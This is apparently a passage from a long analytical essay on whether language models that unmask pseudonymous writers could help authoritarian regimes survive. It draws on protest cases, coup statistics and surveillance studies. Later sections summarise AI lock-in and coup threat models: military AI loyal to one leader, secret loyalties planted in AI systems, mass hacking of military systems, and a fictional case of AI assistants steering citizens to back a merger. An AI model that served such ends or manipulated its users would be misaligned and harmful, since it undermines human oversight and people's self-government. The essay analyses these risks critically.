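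These students behaved as though the march needed them less when others were going. If that is common, silence could lead some committed people to protest who would otherwise have left it to others. But the march was a legal annual event and fairly safe to join at the time. Where the police may shoot or arrest protesters, the safety of a large crowd probably matters much more.

### Nepal, Morocco and China

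Protesters have recently used social media to organise quickly. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had failed to register with it. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested on 8 September, and police killed 19 people that day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day.

Protesters then used Discord, a chat service where people normally use invented names, to debate who should lead the country. The main server had more than 100,000 members, and they favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister on 12 September. Pseudonyms made it easy for thousands of people to join the discussion, but Hami Nepal, the charity that ran the server, operated openly, and its leader, Sudan Gurung, was a public figure. Nepal was a democracy, so organisers had less to fear from being known than they would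 under authoritarian rule.

Morocco is a better test. A group called GenZ 212 used Discord to call for protests about hospitals and schools, and the protests began on 27 September 2025. Its founders kept their names secret, and members used the server to decide when to demonstrate. The police arrested many people in the streets, and by late October prosecutors had brought cases against more than 2,000 people without needing to unmask the founders. The government promised more money for health and education, but the monarchy was never close to falling.

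If the police had identified the founders early, they might have stopped the first call to protest. A day later, stopping it would have been harder, because thousands of people had seen the call and could repeat it. A short-lived movement needs to hide its founders only until others can replace them, but an organiser who has to build trust over several years needs protection for much longer.

In October 2022, a lone protester hung banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. China's White Paper protests began the next month, after a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed at least ten people and many blamed pandemic controls for trapping the victims. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, expressed dissent without writing any forbidden words. A blank sheet would also give a language model no text to analyse for clues about who wrote it.

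People in China sent photographs and videos to Li Ying, an artist in Italy, who published them on his "Teacher Li" account. This let the senders reach a large audience without running public accounts. The risk moved to Li. His identity became known, and police visited his parents in China. The senders also had to trust someone they had never met.

The police later detained some of the participants, including Cao Zhixin, a book editor in Beijing who had gone to a vigil with friends and recorded a video for others to release if she disappeared. Some protesters suspected that the police had traced them through the location of their phones. The blank paper and the relay in Italy had protected what people said but did not hide their presence at the protests.

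In all three countries, people found ways to gather without relying on long-lived pseudonyms. But these cases are a biased sample, because they include only protests that grew large enough to become news. They leave out any protests that never started because people feared being identified.

### What rulers no longer hear

Silencing critics also deprives a ruler of information. The police can use an angry post about food prices as evidence against its writer, but the government can also learn from it that prices are causing anger in a certain town. If such posts disappear, the government may mistake the silence for contentment.

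In each of Kuran's three revolutions, a member of the royal family underestimated the opposition. Louis XVI regarded the middle class as his strongest supporters shortly before it led the revolt against him. In 1917, two days before the Russian monarchy fell, the Tsar's wife dismissed a general strike in the capital as "a hooligan movement". In June 1978 the Shah of Iran still thought the demonstrators were fanatics with no wider appeal. His feared secret police could not report opinions that people kept to themselves.

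Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI to have the same weakness, because a frightened population gives it evasive and censored messages to learn from. In practice, a government would not know how many critical posts were missing or whether one province had become much quieter than another. If it knew that exactly 20% were missing everywhere, it could correct for that.

A government with cheap unmasking could avoid this loss by identifying its critics secretly, punishing almost none of them and continuing to read what they write. It would learn who was unhappy and why, and could respond with money or a new local official. But a secret programme would not frighten people into silence. To do that, the government must let them know that it can find them, and it then learns less because they write less.

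A ruler taken by surprise can still stay in power. Iran's surveillance cameras did not prevent the protests of January 2026, which, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, drew millions of people, but the regime survived by using force. Better information might have let it make concessions earlier or arrest more people before the protests began.

The opposition can misjudge the situation just as badly, because it too sees only what people say in public. Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian Revolution from exile, promised in public that the Shah was about to fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. In December, a month before the Shah left Iran, aides were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out the following April.

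## How autocracies end, and whether digital repression prolongs them

Most dictators who lose power by force are overthrown by insiders, such as generals and ministers, rather than by popular uprisings. Silencing critics can therefore prolong a regime only if it prevents uprisings or makes insiders less likely to turn on the ruler.

### Coups, uprisings and other exits

The political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. *The political economy of ending tyranny* breaks down the 303 dictators who left office by unconstitutional means and whose exits Svolik could classify without ambiguity:

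| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Ordinary people played a direct part in about a fifth of these exits, through uprisings or pressure to democratise. The table leaves out dictators who died naturally, lost an election or lost a vote in a ruling body. It might therefore exclude East Germany's Erich Honecker, because his politburo voted him out, although it did so days after 70,000 people marched through Leipzig.

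Uprisings have since become a more common way for dictators to fall. Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* extends Svolik's data to 2012 and reports that mass protests, strikes and riots caused 4% of autocrats' exits during the Cold War and 12% after it. From 2010 to 2012, which includes the Arab Spring, they caused one in four. The earlier figures are lower than those in the table, probably because they are shares of all exits, including lawful ones.

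Coups have become rarer. They accounted for as much as half of all exits in the 1960s and 1970s but under 10% in the most recent decade of the data, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* attributes part of the decline to the disappearance of military regimes, which usually change leaders by coup. These regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10% afterwards.

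A new leader doesn't always mean a new regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded when the ruling group itself lost control. They found that using changes of leader as a substitute underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. They also found that counting only transitions to democracy overestimates survival by 100%, because one dictatorship often replaces another.

*The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reports that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. That is about 3% a year, or somewhat more, since not all 91 existed for the whole period. Coups ended about 9% of the regimes that fell from 2001 to 2017, and mass movements ended about twice as many.

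These figures suggest a limit on what silencing critics could achieve. Suppose a regime has a 3% chance of ending each year. If it could prevent every mass movement while its other risks stayed the same, that chance would fall to about 2.5%, and its expected lifespan would rise from 33 years to 41.

### When crowds make insiders defect

That limit is probably too low, because the other risks would change too. Protests cause some of the exits that researchers record as coups, resignations or lost elections. In Egypt in 2011, the army pushed Hosni Mubarak out after eighteen days of demonstrations. In Bangladesh in August 2024, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled after the army made clear that its soldiers would not enforce a curfew against the crowds. A researcher could defend more than one choice of a single cause for either event.

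An officer ordered to shoot protesters has to guess whether the regime will survive. He may stand trial if he fires and it falls, or face a firing squad if he refuses and it survives. A larger crowd makes the regime look more likely to fall, so refusing seems safer. It also makes other officers more likely to refuse, so refusals can spread through the army as protest spreads through the public. By keeping crowds small, fear of identification could therefore protect a ruler from his own generals, even if they never read pseudonymous posts.

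Mass movements have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Erica Chenoweth reports that more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in each decade from the 1960s to about 2010, with a peak of 65% in the 1990s. After 2010, fewer than 34% succeeded. This is consistent with the rising share of dictators who fall to revolts, because there were also far more campaigns.

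The timing fits the spread of digital surveillance, but Chenoweth gives several other explanations. Campaigns have relied more on street marches and less on strikes, and governments have learned from one another how to divide them. Campaigns have also become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Fear of identification might have kept people away, but social media might also have let organisers call protests before they had built much support.

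### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study of whether surveillance reduces protest, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines facial recognition in China. It compares 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. The incidents included protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts, and the records included 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies gave to facial-recognition companies.

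When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more cameras. Because purchases followed unrest, a simple comparison would be misleading, as with the secret police in Poland. In this case it would make the equipment look useless or even harmful.

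Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police can't control, to get around part of this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether a protest happens in a given prefecture. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather measurements and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

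One standard deviation more of past police purchases of facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, the same increase reduced it by more than half. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that well-run cities simply had both newer technology and less unrest.

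The estimate is imprecise, and in the basic version the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The weather is also the only part of the comparison that is close to random. A city that bought facial recognition after a protest may also have taken other steps, such as settling a pay dispute. Beraja and colleagues checked for some of these, including changes in police hiring, and the result held, but they couldn't check for all of them.

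However, the same tables show that in average weather, having more facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest, and that prefectures that had built up more of both facial recognition and cameras had more unrest than others. The most likely reason is that officials threatened by unrest buy more of this technology, an effect the weather method does not fully remove.

The study also did not measure whether the regime became more likely to survive. Most of the incidents were local and posed no danger to the Communist Party, and the researchers say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Years of purchases did not prevent the White Paper protests of 2022.

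Linking text to a name might deter people in a similar way, since it also tells the police whom to visit. But a camera can record everyone who walks down a street, while text-based linking misses people who have never posted anything and many who write cautiously, so linking probably has a smaller effect on street protest. It can help the police earlier, though, because an organiser usually writes something before a crowd gathers.

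Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the industry. Two years after its first security contract from an area with unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, much of it for ordinary commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The development of language models doesn't depend on police contracts, because businesses and consumers already pay for it.

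### Arrests in Chinese counties

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) deals more directly with what a government does once it can identify people. In Xu's account, dictators who can't tell which citizens are dangerous can spend money on everyone, for example on schools and clinics, in the hope of keeping potential rebels content. Once surveillance lets them identify the rebels, they can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

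Chinese counties got digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had just received one with changes over the same period in counties that had not. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This method assumes the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways. If officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble, some of the extra arrests would have happened anyway.

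The rise in security spending matters for unmasking because the earlier example assumed a police force with a fixed budget of 100,000 officer-hours, and a government that expects new names to be useful can pay for more. It may not spend the money on patrols. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires were desk officers. Desk analysts would check a language model's matches.

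Xu's result also suggests that unmasking could harm people who never criticise anyone. A town might lose a clinic because its officials no longer need to win the goodwill of residents they can identify and arrest. That harm would be serious even if unmasking did not prolong the regime.

### Regime survival across countries

Neither Chinese study can show whether surveillance keeps governments in power, since the same party ruled throughout. Answering that question requires comparing countries, which Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright did using experts' ratings of how much each government censored, monitored and shut down the internet. They found that dictatorships with more digital repression faced a lower risk of protest. Regimes that survived from 2000 to 2017 also had significantly more digital repression, on average, than those that fell.

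This comparison could understate or overstate how much surveillance helps regimes survive. It could understate the effect because threatened regimes buy more surveillance, as the Chinese police did. It could overstate the effect because rich and well-organised regimes can afford better surveillance and would probably last longer even without it. The experts also gave many of their ratings in hindsight, and may have judged a government more capable because they knew it had survived.

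The same researchers found that dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to torture and kill more opponents. One possible reason is that the police use monitoring to identify whom to hurt, in which case the violence is part of how digital repression works. Another is that a frightened ruler increases every kind of repression at once.

The larger difficulty in applying these results to pseudonymous speech is that the ratings combine very different tools. An internet shutdown, for example, stops people from coordinating but doesn't identify anyone. If shutdowns and censorship account for most of the difference in survival, cheap unmasking would do little to prolong a regime. None of the three studies included a tool that identifies people from their writing, and all their data predate language models that can do this.

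### Officials who leak and complain

Since insiders remove so many dictators, their pseudonyms may matter more than those of ordinary critics. An account called Mujtahidd has posted purported secrets of the Saudi royal family since 2011 and has millions of followers. Saudi officials wanted to know who ran it, and Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, looked up this account and others for them.

Officials are easier to unmask than most people. The candidates may be a few thousand employees of one ministry instead of a whole country, and recall is higher in smaller pools. A ministry also has years of each employee's memos and emails to compare with the posts. Any secrets in the posts narrow the candidates further, because only so many people attended a given meeting.

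Governments can already catch leakers by checking who opened a document, or by giving each recipient a slightly different version and seeing which one appears online. A language model would help them most when an official posts gossip or complaints without copying a document.

A colonel who reads pseudonymous posts by several colleagues who think the war is lost learns that he is not alone, much as a protester does from a crowd. If unmasking stops such posts, each officer may go on believing that the others are loyal. Unmasking is less likely to expose a coup plot, because plotters need only a few people and have strong reasons to talk in private.

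Cheap unmasking could also change the balance of power within the ruling group. In Svolik's theory, a new dictator usually starts out as the first among equals and then tries to weaken the colleagues who could remove him. A tool that shows which of them complain about him would help him do that, but they can foresee this and may act against him before he finds out who they are. The dictator also has to trust whoever operates the tool, because a security chief who knows every minister's secret account could become a threat to him.

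Wrongly accusing a general is more dangerous for a ruler than wrongly accusing a shopkeeper, because it may convince the other generals that loyalty won't protect them. At 90% precision, a ruler who purged twenty officers based on such matches would, on average, remove two who hadn't written the posts attributed to them.

### Citizens who unmask the police

Opponents can use the same methods against the state. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, hackers obtained personal details of about 1,000 police officers, and the opposition Telegram channel Nexta published them. Many officers wore masks, and Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian technologist in the United States, demonstrated software meant to identify them from the visible parts of their faces. Some officers resigned that autumn, but most of the security forces stayed loyal and President Alexander Lukashenko remained in power.

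Exposure might make an officer more reluctant to beat people, because the neighbours would find out and a later government could prosecute. It might also tie the officer more closely to the regime, because someone publicly listed as a torturer has a strong reason to keep it in power. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the opposition can credibly offer leniency to officers who stop.

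Identifying people by matching their writing would work better on censors and propagandists than on riot police, because writing is their job. Paid commenters who paste in slogans reveal very little by doing so, but many probably also have personal accounts where they talk about their lives. Exiles could run the search with an open-weight model, which no company or ministry can switch off.

Activists would still be at a large disadvantage because they lack the state's records and its power to seize phones. They would have to publish names they could not check properly, and a wrong one could endanger an innocent family. A correct name mostly lets them shame someone, though it may also help a foreign government impose sanctions. No published study appears to have measured whether exposing security officers makes them more likely to defect.

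### Iran in 2026

Iran is a hard test of whether surveillance prevents uprisings, because it severely punished online speech in the months before one. After the 2022 protests, the government installed cameras that used AI to detect women who broke the dress code. In March 2025, UN investigators condemned its online and app-based repression, according to UN News' *Iran protests* (2025).

Repression in Iran increased again during and after the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. In August, a police spokesperson said officers had arrested 21,000 "suspects". The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which investigates abuses for the Human Rights Council, found that the authorities had mainly targeted social media users who criticised the war or called for it to end. Courts convicted users on charges such as "propaganda against the state".

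The authorities also switched off the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders who had criticised the government online. They did this without a court order and often without warning. Losing a SIM card cut people off from banking and education as well as phone calls. To get service back, people had to delete posts, publish something supportive of the government or close their accounts. Like the red health codes in Henan, this penalty was easy to impose.

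None of this stopped Iranians from protesting. On 28 December 2025, after the currency had collapsed, shopkeepers in Tehran's Grand Bazaar began to protest. Within two weeks there were demonstrations in all 31 provinces, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the largest since 1979. Food cost about 72% more than a year earlier, so people could see at any market, without needing to read pseudonymous posts, that their neighbours had the same grievance.

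From 8 January the government shut down nearly all internet access, and security forces killed thousands of people over about two days. They used assault rifles and heavy machine guns, as JusticeInfo's *War likely to worsen repression in Iran* reports from the UN mission's findings. Estimates of the number of deaths differ enormously:

| Who made the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 |
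| Human Rights Activists News Agency, cases confirmed by February | 7,015 |
| Local health officials, according to news reports | 30,000 to 36,500 |
| International Centre for Human Rights | at least 43,000 |

The government's figure is almost certainly too low. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* quotes the group's director as saying it has "no credibility whatsoever". Iran International's *UN probe says Iran protest deaths likely far higher than official figures* (2026) reports that the UN mission said credible information pointed to a "much higher" number. The news agency's 7,015 is the best-documented minimum. The agency was reviewing another 11,744 cases, which would bring the total to about 18,800 if all were confirmed. The higher estimates may still be right, since the shutdown made deaths hard to document, but less evidence supports them.

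In September 2026 the UN mission concluded that Iran's protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026).

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technology, with help from foreign Shia militias. That seems right about January, when enough armed men obeyed the order to fire, whereas Bangladesh's army had refused to. A government with automated security forces would depend less on people obeying such orders.

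But one uprising can't show that the surveillance achieved nothing. It may have prevented smaller protests in earlier years, or made the opposition slower to organise and left it without leaders inside the country. Fear may also have mattered little in Iran because so many people had become desperate at once. In Granovetter's terms, the fall in living standards lowered millions of people's thresholds for joining a protest, and a slightly higher risk of identification could not offset that.

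Cheap unmasking would probably have made no difference on 8 January, when the police faced crowds rather than online accounts. It could have been more useful afterwards, for identifying witnesses. Parliament had passed a law in October 2025 that made it a crime to share images with foreign media. Despite the shutdown, the UN mission collected testimonies and footage that appeared to show security forces firing on protesters, according to Iran International. A witness who describes a shooting under a pseudonym has to include details that could give them away. If fear of being identified keeps witnesses silent, the state can hide more of its killings, and soldiers will have less reason to worry about a future trial.

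The regime was still under threat after January. Students protested at several universities from 21 February, and a week later the United States and Israel began a new wave of airstrikes. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had led Iran since 1989, and on 8 March the government named his son Mojtaba as his successor. The Islamic Republic survived, so Khamenei's death would count as an exit by foreign intervention in a dataset of leaders but would not appear as a change in a dataset of regimes.

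The authorities also kept punishing people for the January protests. *Five January protest detainees face execution in northeast Iran* (Heidarkhani 2026) reported in August that five detainees in and near Mashhad had received death sentences or were at risk of them. In November, retirees, workers, students and business owners protested again in several cities over fuel shortages and months of unpaid wages and pensions. The Yeshiva World's *SIMMERING ANGER* put inflation above 83%.

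## Which lock-in scenarios depend on silencing speakers

In 2026 Iran's regime survived a mass uprising, a bombing campaign and the death of its leader, but it could still fall next year. Between 2000 and 2017, dictatorships collapsed at a rate of about 3% a year. A regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07%, less than a fortieth of that rate, to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. By the earlier estimate, preventing every mass movement would lower the yearly risk only to about 2.5%, which would give a regime about one chance in 100 billion of lasting that long.

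A regime can end because the ruler dies, the elite splits, the public revolts, the economy fails, a foreign rival intervenes, or the leaders' values drift until they no longer want what the founders wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these six causes carries a risk of 0.5% a year, for a total of 3%. A regime that eliminated five of them would still have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. Silencing speakers works mainly against revolts and elite splits, so it can't produce lock-in unless something else deals with the other four causes.

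### Succession and the outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of life, are bound to be short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese governments lasted longer but became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, according to extracts in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. Caplan concludes that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on whether it can find successors who share its aims. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders see abroad may destroy their faith in the system.

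Caplan therefore worries about any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and about movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

North Korea doesn't fit this theory neatly. The Kim family has ruled for more than 76 years, according to *Stable totalitarianism* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and has passed power from father to son twice. The regime keeps most of its people from learning about South Korea, and the country has fallen far behind the South economically, as Caplan would expect, but the regime has not collapsed.

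The ruler's death may also matter less than Caplan thought. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Presumably other people remove most dictators before old age does.

### Institutions run by loyal machines

Finnveden and colleagues argue that technology could remove nearly everything that usually ends a regime. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument has three steps.

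First, a regime could store its founders' aims in AI systems that later officials could consult about situations the founders never imagined. These systems would not age, and copies in many places would protect them from damage. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that most of them contain one is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%.

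Second, AI systems could replace the soldiers, officials and workers every government now depends on. No general could then lead a mutiny, and a strike would do little harm. To check whether a system's aims had drifted, the regime could restart an original copy, which would have learned nothing since it was saved, and use it to evaluate the newer one.

Third, a regime that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could watch everybody else. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, so having an AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. In the past, the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade. Another such decade would reduce the cost to between $300 and $15,000 per person a year.

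They doubt that a regime would need to watch people so closely. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space to start one, but it would have little reason to silence critics who couldn't threaten it. They allow two partial exceptions. If hearing certain arguments could change the AI systems' own aims, which they think unlikely, the regime would have to keep those arguments from spreading. It might also have to hold back technologies that could threaten its control, such as AI better than its own.

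A regime could also accept economic stagnation, which would make it easier to keep values fixed. But this works only if the regime has no competitors. Japan almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. The biggest uncertainty is whether anyone can make AI systems reliably loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime can frighten people into confessing or complying but cannot frighten a program, and because automation would leave it with more unemployed and resentful citizens. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if people keep building more powerful AI without making it reliably loyal, the likely result is rule by the AI systems, not a return to ordinary politics.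 The paper's objection is therefore more persuasive about the transition, when a regime would depend on machines it could not fully trust while its citizens still had some power to resist.

### From ten years to a thousand

No regime would need all these technologies at the start. The philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity" in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. A world government that is very likely to survive for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty, and so on.

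Suppose each stage has a 90% chance of success. The government then has about a 48% chance of completing seven stages, which take 1,270 years in total. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each decade would have about one chance in 650,000 of lasting as long.

The doubling is the weak point, because no past regime became steadily safer in this way, and MacAskill relies on AGI to make the future different. Robin Hanson, an economist, adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power on Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't be guaranteed to last forever, though that limit would hardly help the people living under it.

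If something like the doubling is possible, the first stage matters more than its length suggests, because a government that falls in its first decade never reaches the later stages. Raising its chance of surviving that decade from 80% to 88% would also make it 10% more likely to reach year 1,270.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years (quoted in Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% over roughly the next century. The two figures are closer than they look, since 5% spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century. Both are subjective estimates, and Caplan says that answering the question takes guesswork.

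80,000 Hours estimates that a dictator who has the technical means for permanent rule, and tries to achieve it, has only a 5% chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would resist. If fear of being identified weakened that resistance, the estimate would be too low.

### An autocracy that slowly closes off dissent

Unmasking could contribute to lock-in at different stages, depending on how it comes about. These ratings are judgements:

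| Scenario | While opponents could still stop it | Once control is complete |
|---|---|---|
| An established autocracy closes off dissent | Helpful | Redundant if machines have replaced soldiers and officials |
| An elected government entrenches itself | Helpful, mainly against leakers | Helpful at first, then as for an autocracy |
| A small group seizes power with automated forces | Slightly helpful, against insiders who might warn others | Redundant |
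| A world order leaves exiles no refuge | Helpful, against exiles and their contacts | Redundant |

It isn't necessary in any of the four, because a government could reach the same position with other tools.

An established autocracy silences speakers to stop opponents from finding one another. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, argues that governments fall when enough of the people with potential military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from telling each other that they might join one. It can control schools and news media, plant spies among the population, and apply such controls even more thoroughly to its own officials. Linking pseudonymous posts to names could replace some of those spies, especially where officials complain online.

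Unmasking pseudonymous speakers could prolong an authoritarian regime without making it permanent, because the ruler would still grow old, the currency could still collapse and foreign rivals would remain. It would contribute to lock-in only by helping the regime survive until other technologies had removed the remaining causes of collapse.

### An elected government that entrenches itself

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that governments don't have to be authoritarian to use authoritarian methods, and AI greatly reduces the labour and cost of mass surveillance. The US government, though elected, has tried to unmask ICE's critics by demanding their names, but this doesn't show that it will become a dictatorship. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the researcher Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and few democracies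 slide all the way to dictatorship.

Opponents of an elected government have more ways to stop it than opponents of a dictator, including courts, newspapers and the next election. Most people who organise against it use their own names, so unmasking gives the government no new power over them. Leakers are more exposed. For example, an official who learns that the government plans to ignore a court ruling might be willing to reveal the plan only under a pseudonym. If the official stays silent for fear of being identified, voters may not learn of the plan until after the election. Silencing a few such people could do damage far out of proportion to their number, but the damage would be hard to measure because nobody knows what they would have revealed.

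*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay from a student-run review at Georgetown University, argues that citizens still have leverage because they can vote and boycott technology companies. It also advises people to post less online. That would protect individuals from being identified, but if many critics did this, a government that wanted them silent would not need to unmask anyone.

An elected government could also lose its independence without anyone being silenced. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and people vote for whoever offers the most generous material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs make the important decisions. Hadshar's article includes a fictional version in which two AI companies control the official advice, the news and the personal AI assistants that people consult. When citizens ask whether a merger of the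 two companies is dangerous, the assistants give them persuasive reasons to support it. Unmasking speakers would be unnecessary in this scenario because so few people would object.

### A seizure of power with automated forces

Anyone who plans a coup today needs many people to obey or at least stand aside. Hadshar, who also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes three ways in which AI could remove that need. A head of government might have military AI systems trained to obey them personally instead of the law. An AI company's leaders or a foreign state might give the systems a secret loyalty, which could spread to later generations of AI. Or a group with a large lead in hacking might take over many military systems at once.

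In each case the result depends on who controls the machines that day, not on what the public has posted. Unmasking could help the plotters only before then. Engineers would have to train or install the disloyal systems, and one of them might notice something wrong and warn the public under a pseudonym. The plotters could use a language model to try to identify the author, but an employer can usually narrow the search faster by checking who had access to the system.

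Armies may be too careful to deploy such systems without safeguards, although Hadshar fears that a war or an arms race would rush them. Another objection is that one group's lead may not last long. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, expects rivals and eventually open models to match the model's hacking abilities. If they do, nobody could rely on overwhelming force. The post also warns that a smaller group could then disrupt vital digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

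A successful coup would not amount to lock-in either. Hadshar notes that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so going from seizing one government to controlling everything could take a long time. People elsewhere could organise during that time. If the new rulers still depended on human officials, unmasking pseudonymous speakers would help them as it helps any other autocracy.

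### A world without refuge for exiles

Exiles can publish what people at home can't, as Li Ying did from Italy during the White Paper protests. They lose that ability if every country they could flee to belongs to the same political order or returns critics to their governments.

While critics can still find refuge abroad, unmasking them helps a government find their relatives and contacts, who may then stop sending them information. Unmasking would add little under a single world government, because no foreign platforms could refuse its requests and it could make everyone register before posting. The main exception would be old posts, written before registration was required.

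Silencing exiles would also leave much of Caplan's mechanism intact. Finnveden and colleagues summarise Caplan as arguing that Soviet party members lost faith because people in other societies were visibly "richer and happier". As long as freer societies exist, officials can learn this from trade, travel or foreign television without reading anything by a pseudonymous exile.

Such an order might begin with good intentions. Caplan warns that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about totalitarianism. Hanson similarly criticises MacAskill for wanting a central power strong enough to pause change and limit competition between values. 80,000 Hours shares the concern but thinks some global risks may require strong international institutions, and says it doesn't know how to weigh the two dangers.

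Lock-in might not require a single government. MacAskill suggests that if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could each keep their territory indefinitely. Exiles from one might then find shelter in another, if they could get out.

### Whether unmasking matters early or late

The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*, which shares its title with Hadshar's article, argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers could refuse orders, officials could work slowly and workers could bargain. While that remains true, opponents who find one another can still win. On this view, unmasking matters most now, because silencing opponents in the next few years could decide whether a regime survives until it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

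The opposing view is that automation will make dissent harmless whether or not people can speak. The crowd in Leipzig was dangerous to East Germany's rulers partly because the rulers could not be sure their forces would shoot. Automated forces would remove that doubt, and the marchers' numbers would no longer protect them. MacAskill suggests that a dictator with AGI might not need surveillance at all, since most of the population could be AI systems designed to support the regime, and the regime might even be able to design human children's preferences.

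Both sides can be right about what happens after automation, but they disagree about whether public opposition could prevent or delay it. If voters, soldiers or engineers could insist that military AI obey the law rather than one leader, their freedom to speak beforehand would matter a great deal. Silencing critics would change little if rivalry between states forces every army to automate anyway. There is hardly any evidence on this yet. China has invested in police robots and Ukraine uses AI-powered drones and ground vehicles, according to *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, but men with rifles put down Iran's uprising in January 2026.

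A third view is that linking texts to names is a minor part of surveillance at any stage. Governments can combine phone locations, tax records, purchases and facial recognition, and a state that reads the messages on a critic's phone doesn't need to analyze the critic's writing style. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to identify dissenters from vast amounts of data, and they list lie detection alongside surveillance. A reliable lie detector would be far more powerful than unmasking because it could expose opponents who had never written anything.

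This argument is convincing for a rich state that already has access to phones, cameras and payments, but less so for a government that lacks the money or legal authority to collect such data, or whose critics live abroad. All of these governments can read public posts, and can search them with a language model before the rest of the surveillance system exists. The names they find would still be on file if the government later gained wider powers.

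## An estimate of the marginal effect

No published study appears to estimate how much longer authoritarian regimes would last because of cheap unmasking. A simple calculation can give a rough answer and show which assumptions it depends on. It concerns the part of the turnover hazard that comes from popular pressure, such as uprisings:

cut in the popular hazard = c × r × d × k

c is the share of important pseudonymous speech whose authors the government can't already identify. r is the share of those authors whom a language model links to a name, or who believe that it could. d is the share of that group who fall silent. k measures how much uprisings depend on such speech. If losing 10% of it makes uprisings 3% rarer, k is 0.3.

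### Choosing the four values

All the values below are assumptions. A first guess in round numbers gives a cut of about 2%, and a pessimistic guess gives about 30%. The evidence supports lowering r and k from the first guess, which halves the result:

| Input | First guess | Revised | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, speech not already identifiable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
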